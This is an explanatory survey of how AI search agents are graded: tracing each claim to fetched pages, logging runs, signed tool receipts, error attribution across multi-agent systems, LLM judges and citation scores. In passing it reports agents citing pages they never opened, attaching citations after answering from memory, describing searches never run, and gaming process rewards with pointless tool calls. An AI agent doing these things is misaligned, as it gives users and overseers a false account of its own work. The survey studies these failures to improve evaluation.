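# Grading retrieved evidence and source dates in AI agent runs

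## What is graded in an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools. A search agent usually has a search engine and a page reader as its tools, and it ends with a written answer that cites web pages. Developers grade search agents to compare them and to train them, because training needs a score for each attempt. The easiest way to grade an agent is to compare its final answer with a reference answer. A more detailed method splits the answer into claims, which are single, checkable statements, and traces each claim through the record of the agent's work to the page it cites.

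### What a search agent does

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as a loop of planning, searching and summarising. The model plans by breaking the question into parts and writing a search query. An outside search engine runs the query and returns a list of pages, typically with a title, web address and a few lines of text (a snippet) for each. If the agent opens a result, the page reader downloads the page and adds its text to the model's input. The model summarises what it has found and either plans another search or writes the answer. A simple question may take one turn of this loop. On long tasks like the 130 in *Mind2Web 2* (2025), an agent may work for an hour and take hundreds of actions across dozens of websites.

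A tool call is one request to a tool together with what the tool returned. The trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of the whole task, including the model's steps, its tool calls, the returned results and the final answer. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the full sequence of actions and observations, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also includes the model's reasoning. The reasoning is worth keeping because it is sometimes the only place where a grader can see that an answer appeared before any page containing it was retrieved.

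Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) reproduce a short real run in *Retrieved but Not Read*. Their prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The agent ran one search, limited to paypal.com, and opened none of the 18 results. It then confirmed the claim and cited an outdated article from the site, although Enrique Lores had become chief executive on 1 March.

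Someone who reads only the answer sees a confident reply with a respectable source, and would have to read the run to learn that the agent worked from snippets and never opened the article. This is common behaviour. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, opened no page in 53.6% of the episodes in which it searched. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same search results, answers written without opening a page were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the agent opened a page and cited it. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, because the least accurate of the seven also skipped opening pages most often.

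### Why a correct answer is not enough

The PayPal answer was wrong, so checking it against a good answer key would have caught the error. Correct answers without supporting evidence are harder to catch. Chen and colleagues describe a "high-score illusion", in which an agent earns full marks for a correct answer no matter how unsound the run was.

An agent can reach a correct answer by luck, without the evidence to support it. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave a Qwen3-32B model small table puzzles with one missing entry that could change the answer, and allowed it one tool call that would supply the entry. In 21 of 64 cases the model committed to an answer without the evidence, and 11 of those 21 answers were right. The model therefore scored 54 out of 64 when graded on correctness, but 43 when graded on whether the evidence supported its answer. The near-even split between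 lucky and unlucky guesses comes from the design, which pairs each puzzle with one hidden value that makes the guess right and another that makes it wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents get lucky on real questions. On yes/no questions, however, a model with no information will also be right half the time.

Memory is probably the larger problem. A language model can answer many test questions from what it retains of its training data, before it has searched for anything. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several agents without tools on BrowseComp, a well-known set of web-search questions that OpenAI designed to be hard to answer and easy to check. The best of them, MiniMax M2.5, still got 44.5% right, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. With search available, the agents were to a large extent looking for confirmation, since more than half of each model's queries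 started from something that first appeared in its own reasoning rather than in a page it had retrieved.

The same study then kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answers. Average scores fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% with no search. This is consistent with agents relying on memory and using the web to confirm it, but a simpler explanation is that the agents may have believed the remaining documents, some of which were deliberately misleading.

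In practice, it is hard to tell lucky guesses from remembered answers. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) asked six models questions about documents without showing them the documents. On yes/no and two-option questions, the models scored above the 50% expected from chance, which suggests that they remembered some of the answers and guessed the rest. Checking whether the retrieved text contains the answer helps identify such cases. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) looked at 34 questions that a system had answered correctly after incomplete retrieval. For eight of them, the text of the answer appeared nowhere in what the system had retrieved. In one of these cases, the system correctly named Michael Redgrave as the narrator of a 26-episode television series without finding any of the four pieces of evidence that lead to him.

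An answer from an outdated page can also be marked correct, either because the fact hasn't changed or because the answer key is as old as the page. A grader with a key from January 2026 would have marked the PayPal reply correct. In both cases the agent gets credit for a method that fails once the fact changes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured that failure by adding a genuine but outdated document to questions that models already answered correctly. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%.

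### Rewards for outcomes and for steps

These gaps matter more when the grade feeds back into training. An outcome reward gives training credit for the final answer, and a lucky or remembered answer earns as much credit as a researched one. A process reward gives credit for steps along the way, such as running a search or opening a page. Some training schemes combine the two. In *ArenaFlow* (2026), an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) compares two agents, scores each one's research path and final answer separately, and weights the two scores equally. The judge's instructions for the path score cover research design and tool use, and exclude how the agent interpreted what it retrieved.

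Process rewards solve one problem but create another, because an agent that earns credit for searching can learn to make calls that satisfy the check but have no effect on the answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Anthropic advises developers not to require a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that a test's designers did not foresee. It adds that a test which only checks whether an agent searches when it should may produce an agent that searches for almost everything, including who founded Apple. The same guide recommends checking that retrieved sources support the claims in an answer. A grader can check where each claim came from without prescribing the agent's route.

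### Four questions about each claim

Checking claims against sources is older than search agents. Researchers studying invented content in machine-written summaries and dialogue used to run their own human evaluations, with inconsistent terms and guidelines. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common standard, "attributable to identified sources", and in 2023 the ALCE benchmark scored citations by recall and precision. This work graded single answers. *Mind2Web 2* extended the approach to the long answers of search agents, though its judge still receives only the answer and the pages it cites. Grading the run itself came later. Zhan and colleagues compare their benchmark with 11 earlier ones, of which only two, both from 2026, examine the trajectory. Grading runs is now common enough to be a product feature, and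 OpenAI's *Trace grading* documents a tool for scoring an agent's full log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning.

For each claim in an agent's answer, a grader can check whether the agent fetched the cited page, whether the page supports the claim, whether the agent used the page, and whether the page is current.

A grader can tell from the run whether the agent fetched a source. A fetched source is a page or passage whose content a tool returned to the agent during the run. In the PayPal case, the agent fetched some snippets but cited an article it had not fetched, so the article fails this check.

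Rashkin and colleagues test for support by asking whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to [the source], [the claim]." The reader may have to infer the claim from what the source states. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although the passage never states his age. A supported claim can still be false, because the source itself may be wrong.

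Whether an agent used a source is harder to establish. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can take "Berlin" from a retrieved page and cite the page, or it can produce "Berlin" from memory and then attach a page that agrees. The text is identical in both cases, but the second citation is post-rationalised and gives the wrong origin for the answer. Answering from memory is acceptable, and Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model should then name its memory as the source or leave the citation out.

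Whether a source is current depends on both the page and the date the question asks about. A stale source was once right but no longer holds at that date. Ahmed and colleagues mention *Chevron*, the doctrine under which American courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. A page that presents the doctrine as settled law is a good source for a question about 2010 but a stale one for a question about 2026. Even a page fetched today may be out of date, because the fetching service may return a stored copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested this on 90 public pages and found 20 stale answers from one provider's service, along with three misses that staleness could not explain.

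### An invented example

In this invented example, someone asks a search agent on 1 October about the ferry from Port Ellery to Gannet Island. The agent's answer contains five claims, each with a citation.

| Claim | What happened in the run | Fetched | Supported | Used | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1. An adult ticket costs €12. | The agent opened the operator's present fares page, which lists €12, and took the price from it. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
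| C2. The last boat back leaves at 19:30. | The agent opened the summer timetable and copied the time. A winter timetable, with a last boat at 18:00, had replaced it on 15 September. | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| C3. The crossing takes 40 minutes. | The agent cited the harbour authority's page, which is up to date and gives 40 minutes. No tool returned that page during the run. | **No** | Yes | **No** | Yes |
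| C4. Bicycles travel free. | The agent opened the current luggage page and based the claim on it. The page offers free travel only for folding bicycles and charges €5 for others. | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| C5. The service began in 1962. | The agent opened a current history page that gives 1962, but the date came from the model's memory. It would have written 1962 whatever the page contained. | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |

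The agent fetched the cited page for four of the five claims, so 80% pass the check on fetching. Requiring support as well removes C4 and leaves 60%. Requiring use removes C5, leaving C1 and C2, or 40%. Requiring currency removes C2. Only C1 is left, at 20%. (C3 went out at the start, and would have failed on use anyway, since an agent cannot use a page that it never received.)

A grader with an up-to-date answer key and no access to the run would give this agent 60%, because C1, C3 and C5 are true. Giving the grader the cited pages would not lower that figure, since the pages for all three claims are current and support them. Only the run distinguishes C1 from C3 and C5. Individually, the fetching, support and currency checks each pass four of the five claims, and the use check passes three. The final figure is only 20% because a claim must pass all four checks. Applying the checks in a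 different order would change the intermediate figures but not the final one.

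## Recording the run and tracing each claim to a fetched page

In the ferry example, the grader knew from a log that the agent had opened the fares page but never fetched the harbour authority's page. The software around the model writes this log while the agent works. The agent's own account can't replace the log, because a model can describe a search it never ran.

### What the log must hold

To check claims against a run, a grader needs six things for each tool call.

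| Item | Why a grader needs it |
|---|---|
| The query, exactly as sent | It shows what the agent was looking for, and whether the answer was already in the query. |
| The address, before and after any redirect | It matches a citation to a fetch. |
| The text returned to the model | It is the evidence the agent had. |
| The retrieval time | It shows when the copy arrived, though not how old it was, since a fetching service may return a stored copy. |
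| A hash of the text | It shows whether the saved text has changed since the run. |
| The kind of result: search snippet, full page, extract or summary | It shows whether the agent opened the page or only saw it listed. |

A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing a single character produces a different string. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, so the log must contain both the text and the hash. A grader can compare the hash with that of a newer copy of the page, but the two may differ only because the page shows a different advertisement.

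A logged URL does not show how much of the page reached the model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a test set whose documents average 5,179 words. Its search tool returns five documents at a time and cuts each to its first 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer still appears in the shortened text of at least one document. For the rest, the log could list the right document even though the agent never received the part with the answer.

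Some systems rewrite the page before the main model sees it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MS-Agent, in which a smaller model summarises at most 50,000 characters of each page. Pages under 2,000 characters go through unchanged. A log of such a system should keep the downloaded page as well as the summary, because summarising may introduce errors.

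The amount of source text an agent is given also affects how well it cites. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, gave a small model either 400 or 1,500 characters from the start of each source. With the longer extracts, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for sources the agent had found itself, and from 0.37 to 0.58 for sources taken from the reference lists of real papers. The longer extracts also reached past the abstract, so the gain may come partly from which text the model saw rather than how much.

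Outsiders who grade commercial products often have no log of the run. Zhan and colleagues wrote software to rebuild runs from what the products display on their web pages, and checked the results by hand. This method recovers only what the provider chooses to show. Grok's interface shows no planning steps, so the study has no scores for Grok's planning errors.

### Why re-opening the page is a different test

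Saved text lets a grader check whether the agent had support for a claim when it wrote the answer. Without it, the grader can open the cited page, but can only check whether the page supports the claim now. Suppose the ferry operator raises its adult fare to €13 on 5 October and the grader visits on 10 October. The page now contradicts claim C1, although the agent read it correctly on 1 October. The opposite error happens with C3, which passes although the agent never fetched the cited page.

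*LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for long web searches, revisits cited URLs in one of its two grading stages. According to its documentation, pages may change, redirect, disappear or become blocked, so each visit is a new observation. Hirsch and colleagues instead take every document from the log, which also avoids paywalls and differences in how programs read a page.

They also use the log for the fetching check, discarding any citation whose address is not among the pages the system retrieved. This mostly means comparing two lists, but the check has to allow for redirects and for addresses that differ only in a tracking code, or it will reject good citations.

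### Signed receipts for tool calls

An answer can also misreport the tool calls themselves. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a signed receipt for each call. When the model requests a tool, separate software called the runtime runs it, stores a receipt, and passes the result and the receipt's identifier to the model.

| Field | Contents | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
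| Identifier | A unique code | The answer refers to it, and an unknown code exposes an invented call. |
| Tool name | "email_search" | It records which tool ran. |
| Input hash | Hash of the inputs | It ties the receipt to one query or address. |
| Output hash | Hash of the raw result | It exposes later changes to a saved result. |
| Result count | 3 | The checker compares it with any number in the answer. |
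| Facts | Sender and subject of an email | The checker compares them with names, dates or prices in the answer. |
| Timestamp | Time of the call, in milliseconds | It places the call in the run. |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | It records how long the call took. |
| Signature | A hash made with a secret key | It shows that the runtime issued the receipt. |

The model has no access to the secret key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that did not happen. But in the formula printed in the paper, the signature covers only the identifier, tool name, two hashes and timestamp. It omits the result count and the facts, despite the paper's claim that changing the count would invalidate the signature. A developer who adopts the scheme should sign every field.

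The runtime prompts the model to tag each claim with the receipt behind it and the type of claim, such as a direct report, an inference or a statement that nothing was found. The checking software then looks up the receipt. If the answer gives a count of five emails and the receipt records three, the count is wrong. If no claim refers to a receipt, the answer has omitted that call. The omission may be harmless, since many searches find nothing useful, or it may mean that the agent ignored evidence against its answer.

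Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated replies in four languages, of which 1,200 contained an inserted error. It detected 94.2% of invented calls, 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It detected fewer of the inferences presented as direct results (82.3%) and citations to pages the agent never fetched (78.4%). The test contained no omitted calls, so there is no detection rate for them.

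Basu reports detecting 91% of errors overall, with false alarms on 4% of the clean replies. But the six kinds of error are equally common in the test, so the overall rate should equal the average of their separate rates, which is only 87%. Even 87% is well above the 68% for the best competing method, a classifier trained on features of the reply. Basu inserted the errors by simple rules, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and real errors may be harder to catch.

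A valid receipt shows that a tool ran and returned a particular result, but not that the model read or used that result. In the ferry example, C1 and C5 would both have valid receipts for pages containing the right figure, although the agent took the price from its page and the founding date from memory. C4 would also have a valid receipt, even though it misstates the rule on bicycles. Basu acknowledges that receipts can miss a misleading paraphrase, so a separate check is needed to establish whether the page supports the claim.

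### Finding the stage that introduced an error

In many research systems, information passes through several agents before it reaches the reader. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. A claim with a sound citation in the notes may appear in the report without it.

Hirsch and colleagues test each agent invocation separately, an invocation being one agent's turn at its task. They collect everything the agent received and everything it wrote, and divide both into information units, which are pieces of text with any citations attached. Some units are snippets copied from a page, for which the only test is whether the full page supports the snippet. The rest are text that an agent composed. The method assumes that the agent's inputs are correct, so that it blames an agent only for errors the agent adds.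 It then takes each composed sentence through up to four checks:

1. An LLM judge copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together do not support all of it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. The judge sets aside passages that have no citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. If the sentence has no citation of its own, it is an uncited output.
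4. The judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If those passages do not support it, the citations are insufficient.

The first check tests whether the inputs support a sentence, and the later checks test whether its citations do. For example, a researcher agent wrote that a $1 billion investment by PwC was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The release gives the investment but not the percentage, which came from other documents the agent had received. The method therefore labels the sentence as having insufficient citations, whereas a grader with only the cited page might have called the percentage invented. On a set of 50 sentences, the method's labels matched human labels 76% of the time.

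The method traces an error in the final report by first testing the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent made no mistake, the method moves back to whichever agent supplied the supporting passages, and continues until it finds an error or reaches a downloaded page. Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. The table covers the main agents that write text.

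| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter (drafts the chapters) | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (summaries) | 0.9% | 0% |
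| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summaries) | 14.9% | 0% |

The orchestrator introduced most of the final errors in all three systems, although in AI-Q and MS-Agent it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the researcher. This is partly because much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report. The method also tests the orchestrator first, so if a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and never examines the researcher.

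Hallucinations made up about 31% of the final errors in AI-Q and 11% in MS-Agent, and the rest were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit, hallucinations made up 95%. TrajectoryKit runs the same small model at every stage, while the other two use a stronger model for their orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues think the model matters more than the arrangement of agents, but they did not test this by swapping the models.

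Citation recall, the share of claims fully supported by their citations, rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 tasks when AI-Q's orchestrator was told not to use information without a citation. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be due to chance.

### Following a claim through the whole run

Some errors matter mainly because later steps build on them. Zhan and colleagues break the whole run into single claims and planned actions, and compute a separate score for each kind of failure. Two of the scores are simple ratios:

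- Grounding hallucination = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims.
- Propagation hallucination = actions built on an earlier hallucination / all actions.

The grader first checks each claim in the final report against the documents cited for it. If they don't support the claim, the grader searches everything else the agent retrieved. The claim is misattributed if another retrieved document supports it, and fabricated if none does. The grader needs the log to tell these apart, because the agent fetched the page that supports a misattributed claim but did not cite it.

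Across six systems, the share of claims that were fabricated ranged from 9.8% (Perplexity) to 15.1% (Grok), and the share that were misattributed ranged from 7.5% (OpenAI) to 21.4% (Salesforce). These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test consists mostly of tasks on which two other agents had hallucinated heavily. In the five systems whose planning was visible, fewer than 2% of planned actions were based on earlier hallucinations. In Gemini and OpenAI's system, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run.

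*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes DRIFT, a method for tracking individual claims. An LLM reads the run and keeps a ledger of the agent's claims. Each entry records the claim, its type, the step that introduced it, the step where it first affected the work, the later steps that reused it, and whether the agent treated it as tentative or settled. A second stage rates the evidence for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. A search snippet alone counts as weak evidence. A third stage marks an error only where the agent relied on an unsupported or contradicted claim, so a guess that the agent later dropped is not counted as an error.

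Experts labeled the errors in 2,790 real runs to test DRIFT. They found at least one error in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer. Retrieval steps were common but seldom went wrong, while error rates were much higher in steps where the agent made decisions or finished its answer. This fits the finding that orchestrators introduce most errors, and the method behind it does not work backwards from the end of the run.

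On 1,000 of these runs, DRIFT scored between 48 and 55 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The same four models scored between 22 and 34 when they simply read the run and listed the errors. DRIFT was much worse at finding the first error, which it identified in only 20% to 24% of runs and in 7% to 12% of the hardest ones. Automated tracing at this level of accuracy can show where a system tends to fail over many runs, but it is a weak basis for blaming one step in a particular run.

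### Live web or frozen corpus

A complete log makes the grading repeatable, but not the run. On the live web, pages and the search engine change, so an unchanged agent may score differently next month. A frozen corpus, a fixed collection of saved pages with its own search tool, removes that variation.

The search tool alone can make a large difference to an agent's accuracy. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a stronger search model, using the same documents. On the live web, a change in the search engine could cause a similar shift, which a grader might wrongly attribute to the agent.

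Building a frozen corpus takes a lot of work, and some questions have to be dropped. Chen, Ma and colleagues began with the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp. They dropped 124 because a model failed to supply evidence for the answer, and 137 because they could not download every page it cited. People then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 and kept 830. The final corpus has 100,195 documents, and its questions probably rely disproportionately on pages that are easy to download. *UniACE* (2026) also moved BrowseComp offline, and used web-browsing agents to find replacement pages for tasks whose original sources had broken.

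*RAVine* (2025) gives the agent a larger collection of about 11 million pages, with separate tools for searching and for fetching a page, so seeing a page listed is distinct from opening it. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) uses two even larger crawls, one collected in 2022 and the other between 2013 and 2024. A corpus that ends in 2024 cannot be used to test whether an agent would find newer information, such as this autumn's ferry timetable.

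*WebRetriever* (2026) also notes that saved pages make it hard to observe how agents explore the web and cope with changes to it. Relying on saved pages may also hurt training. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that agents trained on static or simulated web data did consistently worse than agents of the same size trained on the live web. But the agents came from different projects, so other differences may have contributed.

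An agent searching the live web may also find the test's answers online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents on six sets of medical questions and estimated that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. In one older set, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The researchers detected the leaks by searching the logs for the addresses of known question banks and for retrieved text that repeated the question or gave its answer. They recommend isolated test environments and open search logs.

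A compromise is to let the agent use the live web and then grade it from a complete log. *LongSearchEval* keeps the records of 1,600 runs, so other researchers can recompute its scores without going online. A new run may still find different pages, so anyone comparing two agents this way should run them at about the same time, and preferably more than once.

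## Checking that the source supports the claim

To check whether a source supports what the agent wrote, a grader splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citations, obtains the source text that the agent read, judges whether the text supports the claim, and combines the judgments into a score. Every step involves a choice that can change the score for the same answer.

### Splitting the answer into claims

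The simplest unit is the sentence. TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), grades sentences in its track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model writes an answer from retrieved passages. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe how its assessors label each sentence:

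- Full support: the cited passage supports everything in the sentence.
- Partial support: it supports some of the sentence but not the rest.
- No support: it supports none of it. A sentence without a citation also gets this label.

The middle label, partial support, exists mainly because many sentences make more than one claim. For example, a sentence might say "An adult ticket costs €12 and the crossing takes 40 minutes" and cite the ferry operator's fares page. If the page gives only the price, the sentence gets partial support. Splitting it into two claims shows which half lacks support.

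Splitting can also introduce errors. "Folding bicycles travel free and others cost €5" might become "bicycles travel free", which the operator's page contradicts. "It takes 40 minutes" makes no sense without the sentence before it, so the judge should see some of the surrounding text. Splitting also changes the weights, since a sentence with five figures counts five times as much as one with a single figure.

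Some sentences in an answer contain nothing to check. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to mark statements that don't help answer the question, so that "That's a great question!" doesn't count as an unsupported claim.

### Pairing claims with citations

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, extract citations with an ordinary program that recognises numbered references, footnotes and links. They treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering the uncited sentences before it. This rule suits a writer who cites once per paragraph, but it can apply a citation to more than the writer meant. Suppose an answer reads: "The ferry runs all year. Dogs are welcome. An adult ticket costs €12." If a link to the fares page follows the last sentence, all three sentences are checked against that page, and the first two probably fail.

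Under the opposite rule, a citation covers only its own sentence, so the first two sentences have no citation. The answer loses marks under either rule, but for different reasons. Developers can avoid much of the problem by instructing the agent to cite a source after every claim.

The citation may also give the wrong address. In *Mind2Web 2*, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator sometimes opened the right page and then cited an address that differed from the real one by a few words. A grader with only the answer would find a broken link and would need the log to see that the agent had read a suitable page.

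### Obtaining the source text

If the run did not save the text of its sources, a grader must download each page again, and some pages will be dead or behind a paywall. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the addresses they tried, and excluded those sources from any calculation that needed the text. Onweller and colleagues instead count an unreadable page as a failure on a separate check for working links.

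A citation score depends on how the grader treats pages it can't read. Suppose an answer has 100 citations, the grader can read 85 of the pages, and 60 of those support their claims. The score is 71% if the grader leaves out the unreadable pages and 60% if it counts them as failures. A grader should report the number of unreadable pages alongside either figure.

ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions, has the systems under test supply excerpts from their sources, and the judge checks the claims against those excerpts (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*). If only a title is available, the judge can award half credit. Using excerpts avoids many paywalls, but the judge depends on the system to quote accurately and not to leave out a sentence that changes the meaning. Comparing the excerpts with the log would catch misquotation.

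A successful download may still be incomplete. In a check of *Mind2Web 2*, four judgments were wrong because the evidence was in a part of the page that opens only when clicked.

### Judging support

Early systems, such as ALCE in 2023, used an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another. Many newer evaluations use an LLM judge, which can read longer pages, follow detailed instructions and explain its verdict. An entailment model is usually cheaper to run, but it may have to read a long page in pieces. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compares eight LLM judges, and Thakur and colleagues compare an LLM with people, but neither study tests an entailment model on the same citations.

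The instructions also need to define support. The TREC prompt suggests a test much like Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" question. A grader also has to choose between a yes/no label and one with a middle level for partial support. That middle level can be too generous. A judge might give it to the bicycle claim in the ferry example because the page mentions free travel, even though the claim would mislead anyone with an ordinary bicycle.

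Some claims need several sources to support them. For example, "The ferry is cheaper than the plane" may need one page for each fare, and a judge that reads one page at a time would find that neither supports the comparison. To save money, TREC's assessors judged only the first citation of each sentence, so a sentence that needed two sources could be rated partially supported at best. Thakur and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once, but they had the impression that it judged better with one. A reasonable compromise is to test the sources together when checking the claim and separately when checking each citation.

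### How reliable the judges are

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its labels with human ones. The raw agreement rate can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an example, although its judge checks whether cited works exist, not whether they support a claim. The judge's pipeline agreed with a human on 96% of 50 citations, but 44 of the 50 were real, so a program that called every citation real would have scored 88%. On a set of 73 fabricated citations, the pipeline caught 78%.

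Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

TREC's 2024 comparison of human and GPT-4o judgments of support is one of the largest. Human assessors labeled 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o labeled the same pairs. They chose the same label, out of three, 56% of the time. Given how often each used the three labels, they would agree about 34% of the time by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.33. GPT-4o was more generous, choosing "no support" for 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the humans. On a further 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the label probably influenced them, so the higher figure is weaker evidence that GPT-4o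 judges support well.

The human labels were not a reliable standard either. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of the disputed pairs to another person to judge afresh. Among pairs from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others may have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o, by contrast, sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or labelled a passage as partial support because it was on a similar theme.

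A second LLM, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the human assessors on the disputed pairs. Two LLM judges may therefore make the same errors, so their agreement does not replace a human check.

Judges do better at ranking whole systems than at grading single sentences, because some errors cancel out over many sentences. Across the 45 submissions, GPT-4o's rankings and the human rankings had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, where 1 means the same order. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found a similar pattern with a different judge, GPT-OSS 120B, whose scores followed the human scores closely for whole systems but varied more on individual questions.

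Smaller recent checks report closer agreement:

- *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which grades citations in Chinese legal reports, gives a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and a legal expert.
- *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on five kinds of citation judgment, with three human annotators and 200 samples for each. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.
- In *LLMpedia* (2026), experts agreed with 88% to 94% of the judge's verdicts that evidence supported a claim or was insufficient. The experts saw each verdict before deciding, which may have raised the rate.

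These studies used different labels and materials, so they do not show that judges have improved since TREC's 2024 test.

#### Strict and lenient judges

Leung and colleagues measured how judges err in each direction. They took a report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by writing that a Taylor series is a finite sum when the cited textbook describes an infinite one. The report contained 624 pairs of claims and citations. Six LLMs labelled each pair, and a human reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. The citation supported the claim in 18.4% of the pairs.

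The eight judges caught most of the altered claims, from about 86% of the subtlest changes to nearly all of the plain negations. Their main error was rejecting good citations. Kappa for factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences in accuracy between the judges were too small to distinguish from chance. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

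Judges with similar accuracy could still have very different biases. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.65 on F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67. The published figures imply these error rates:

| Judge | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | about 14% |

Suppose that 70 of an answer's 100 citations support their claims. At these error rates, GPT-OSS-120B would report about 38% and GPT-5.4-mini about 61%. A grader who has measured a judge's error rates on labelled examples can correct for them:

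- True rate = (reported rate − bad citations accepted) / (1 − good citations rejected − bad citations accepted).

For GPT-OSS-120B, this gives (0.38 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.47 − 0.02), or about 0.7. The correction works only if the labelled examples resemble the answers being tested. Leung and colleagues used a single report they had deliberately made difficult, so their rates may not apply to ordinary answers.

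The available labels may partly explain why GPT-4o looked lenient at TREC while these judges looked strict. GPT-4o often chose "partial support" where a human chose "no support", and a yes/no judge can't choose "partial support". Leung and colleagues also told their judges to fail any claim they couldn't verify from the page. The TREC assessors may also have been too harsh, since the person who re-examined the disputed pairs judged half of them fully supported.

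LLM judges have other known biases when they compare whole answers, such as preferring longer answers or their own. These biases have less room to operate when the judge checks one claim against one page, but a developer should still avoid having a model grade its own citations. Before relying on any judge, a developer should have people, ideally two, label a sample of good and bad citations by hand, then report separately how often the judge rejects good citations and how often it accepts bad ones.

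### Citation recall and precision

The last step turns the judgments into a score. Like ALCE, many newer benchmarks report citation recall and precision, which Hwang and colleagues define as follows:

- Citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations / all claims.
- Citation precision = citations that fully or partly support their claim / all citations.

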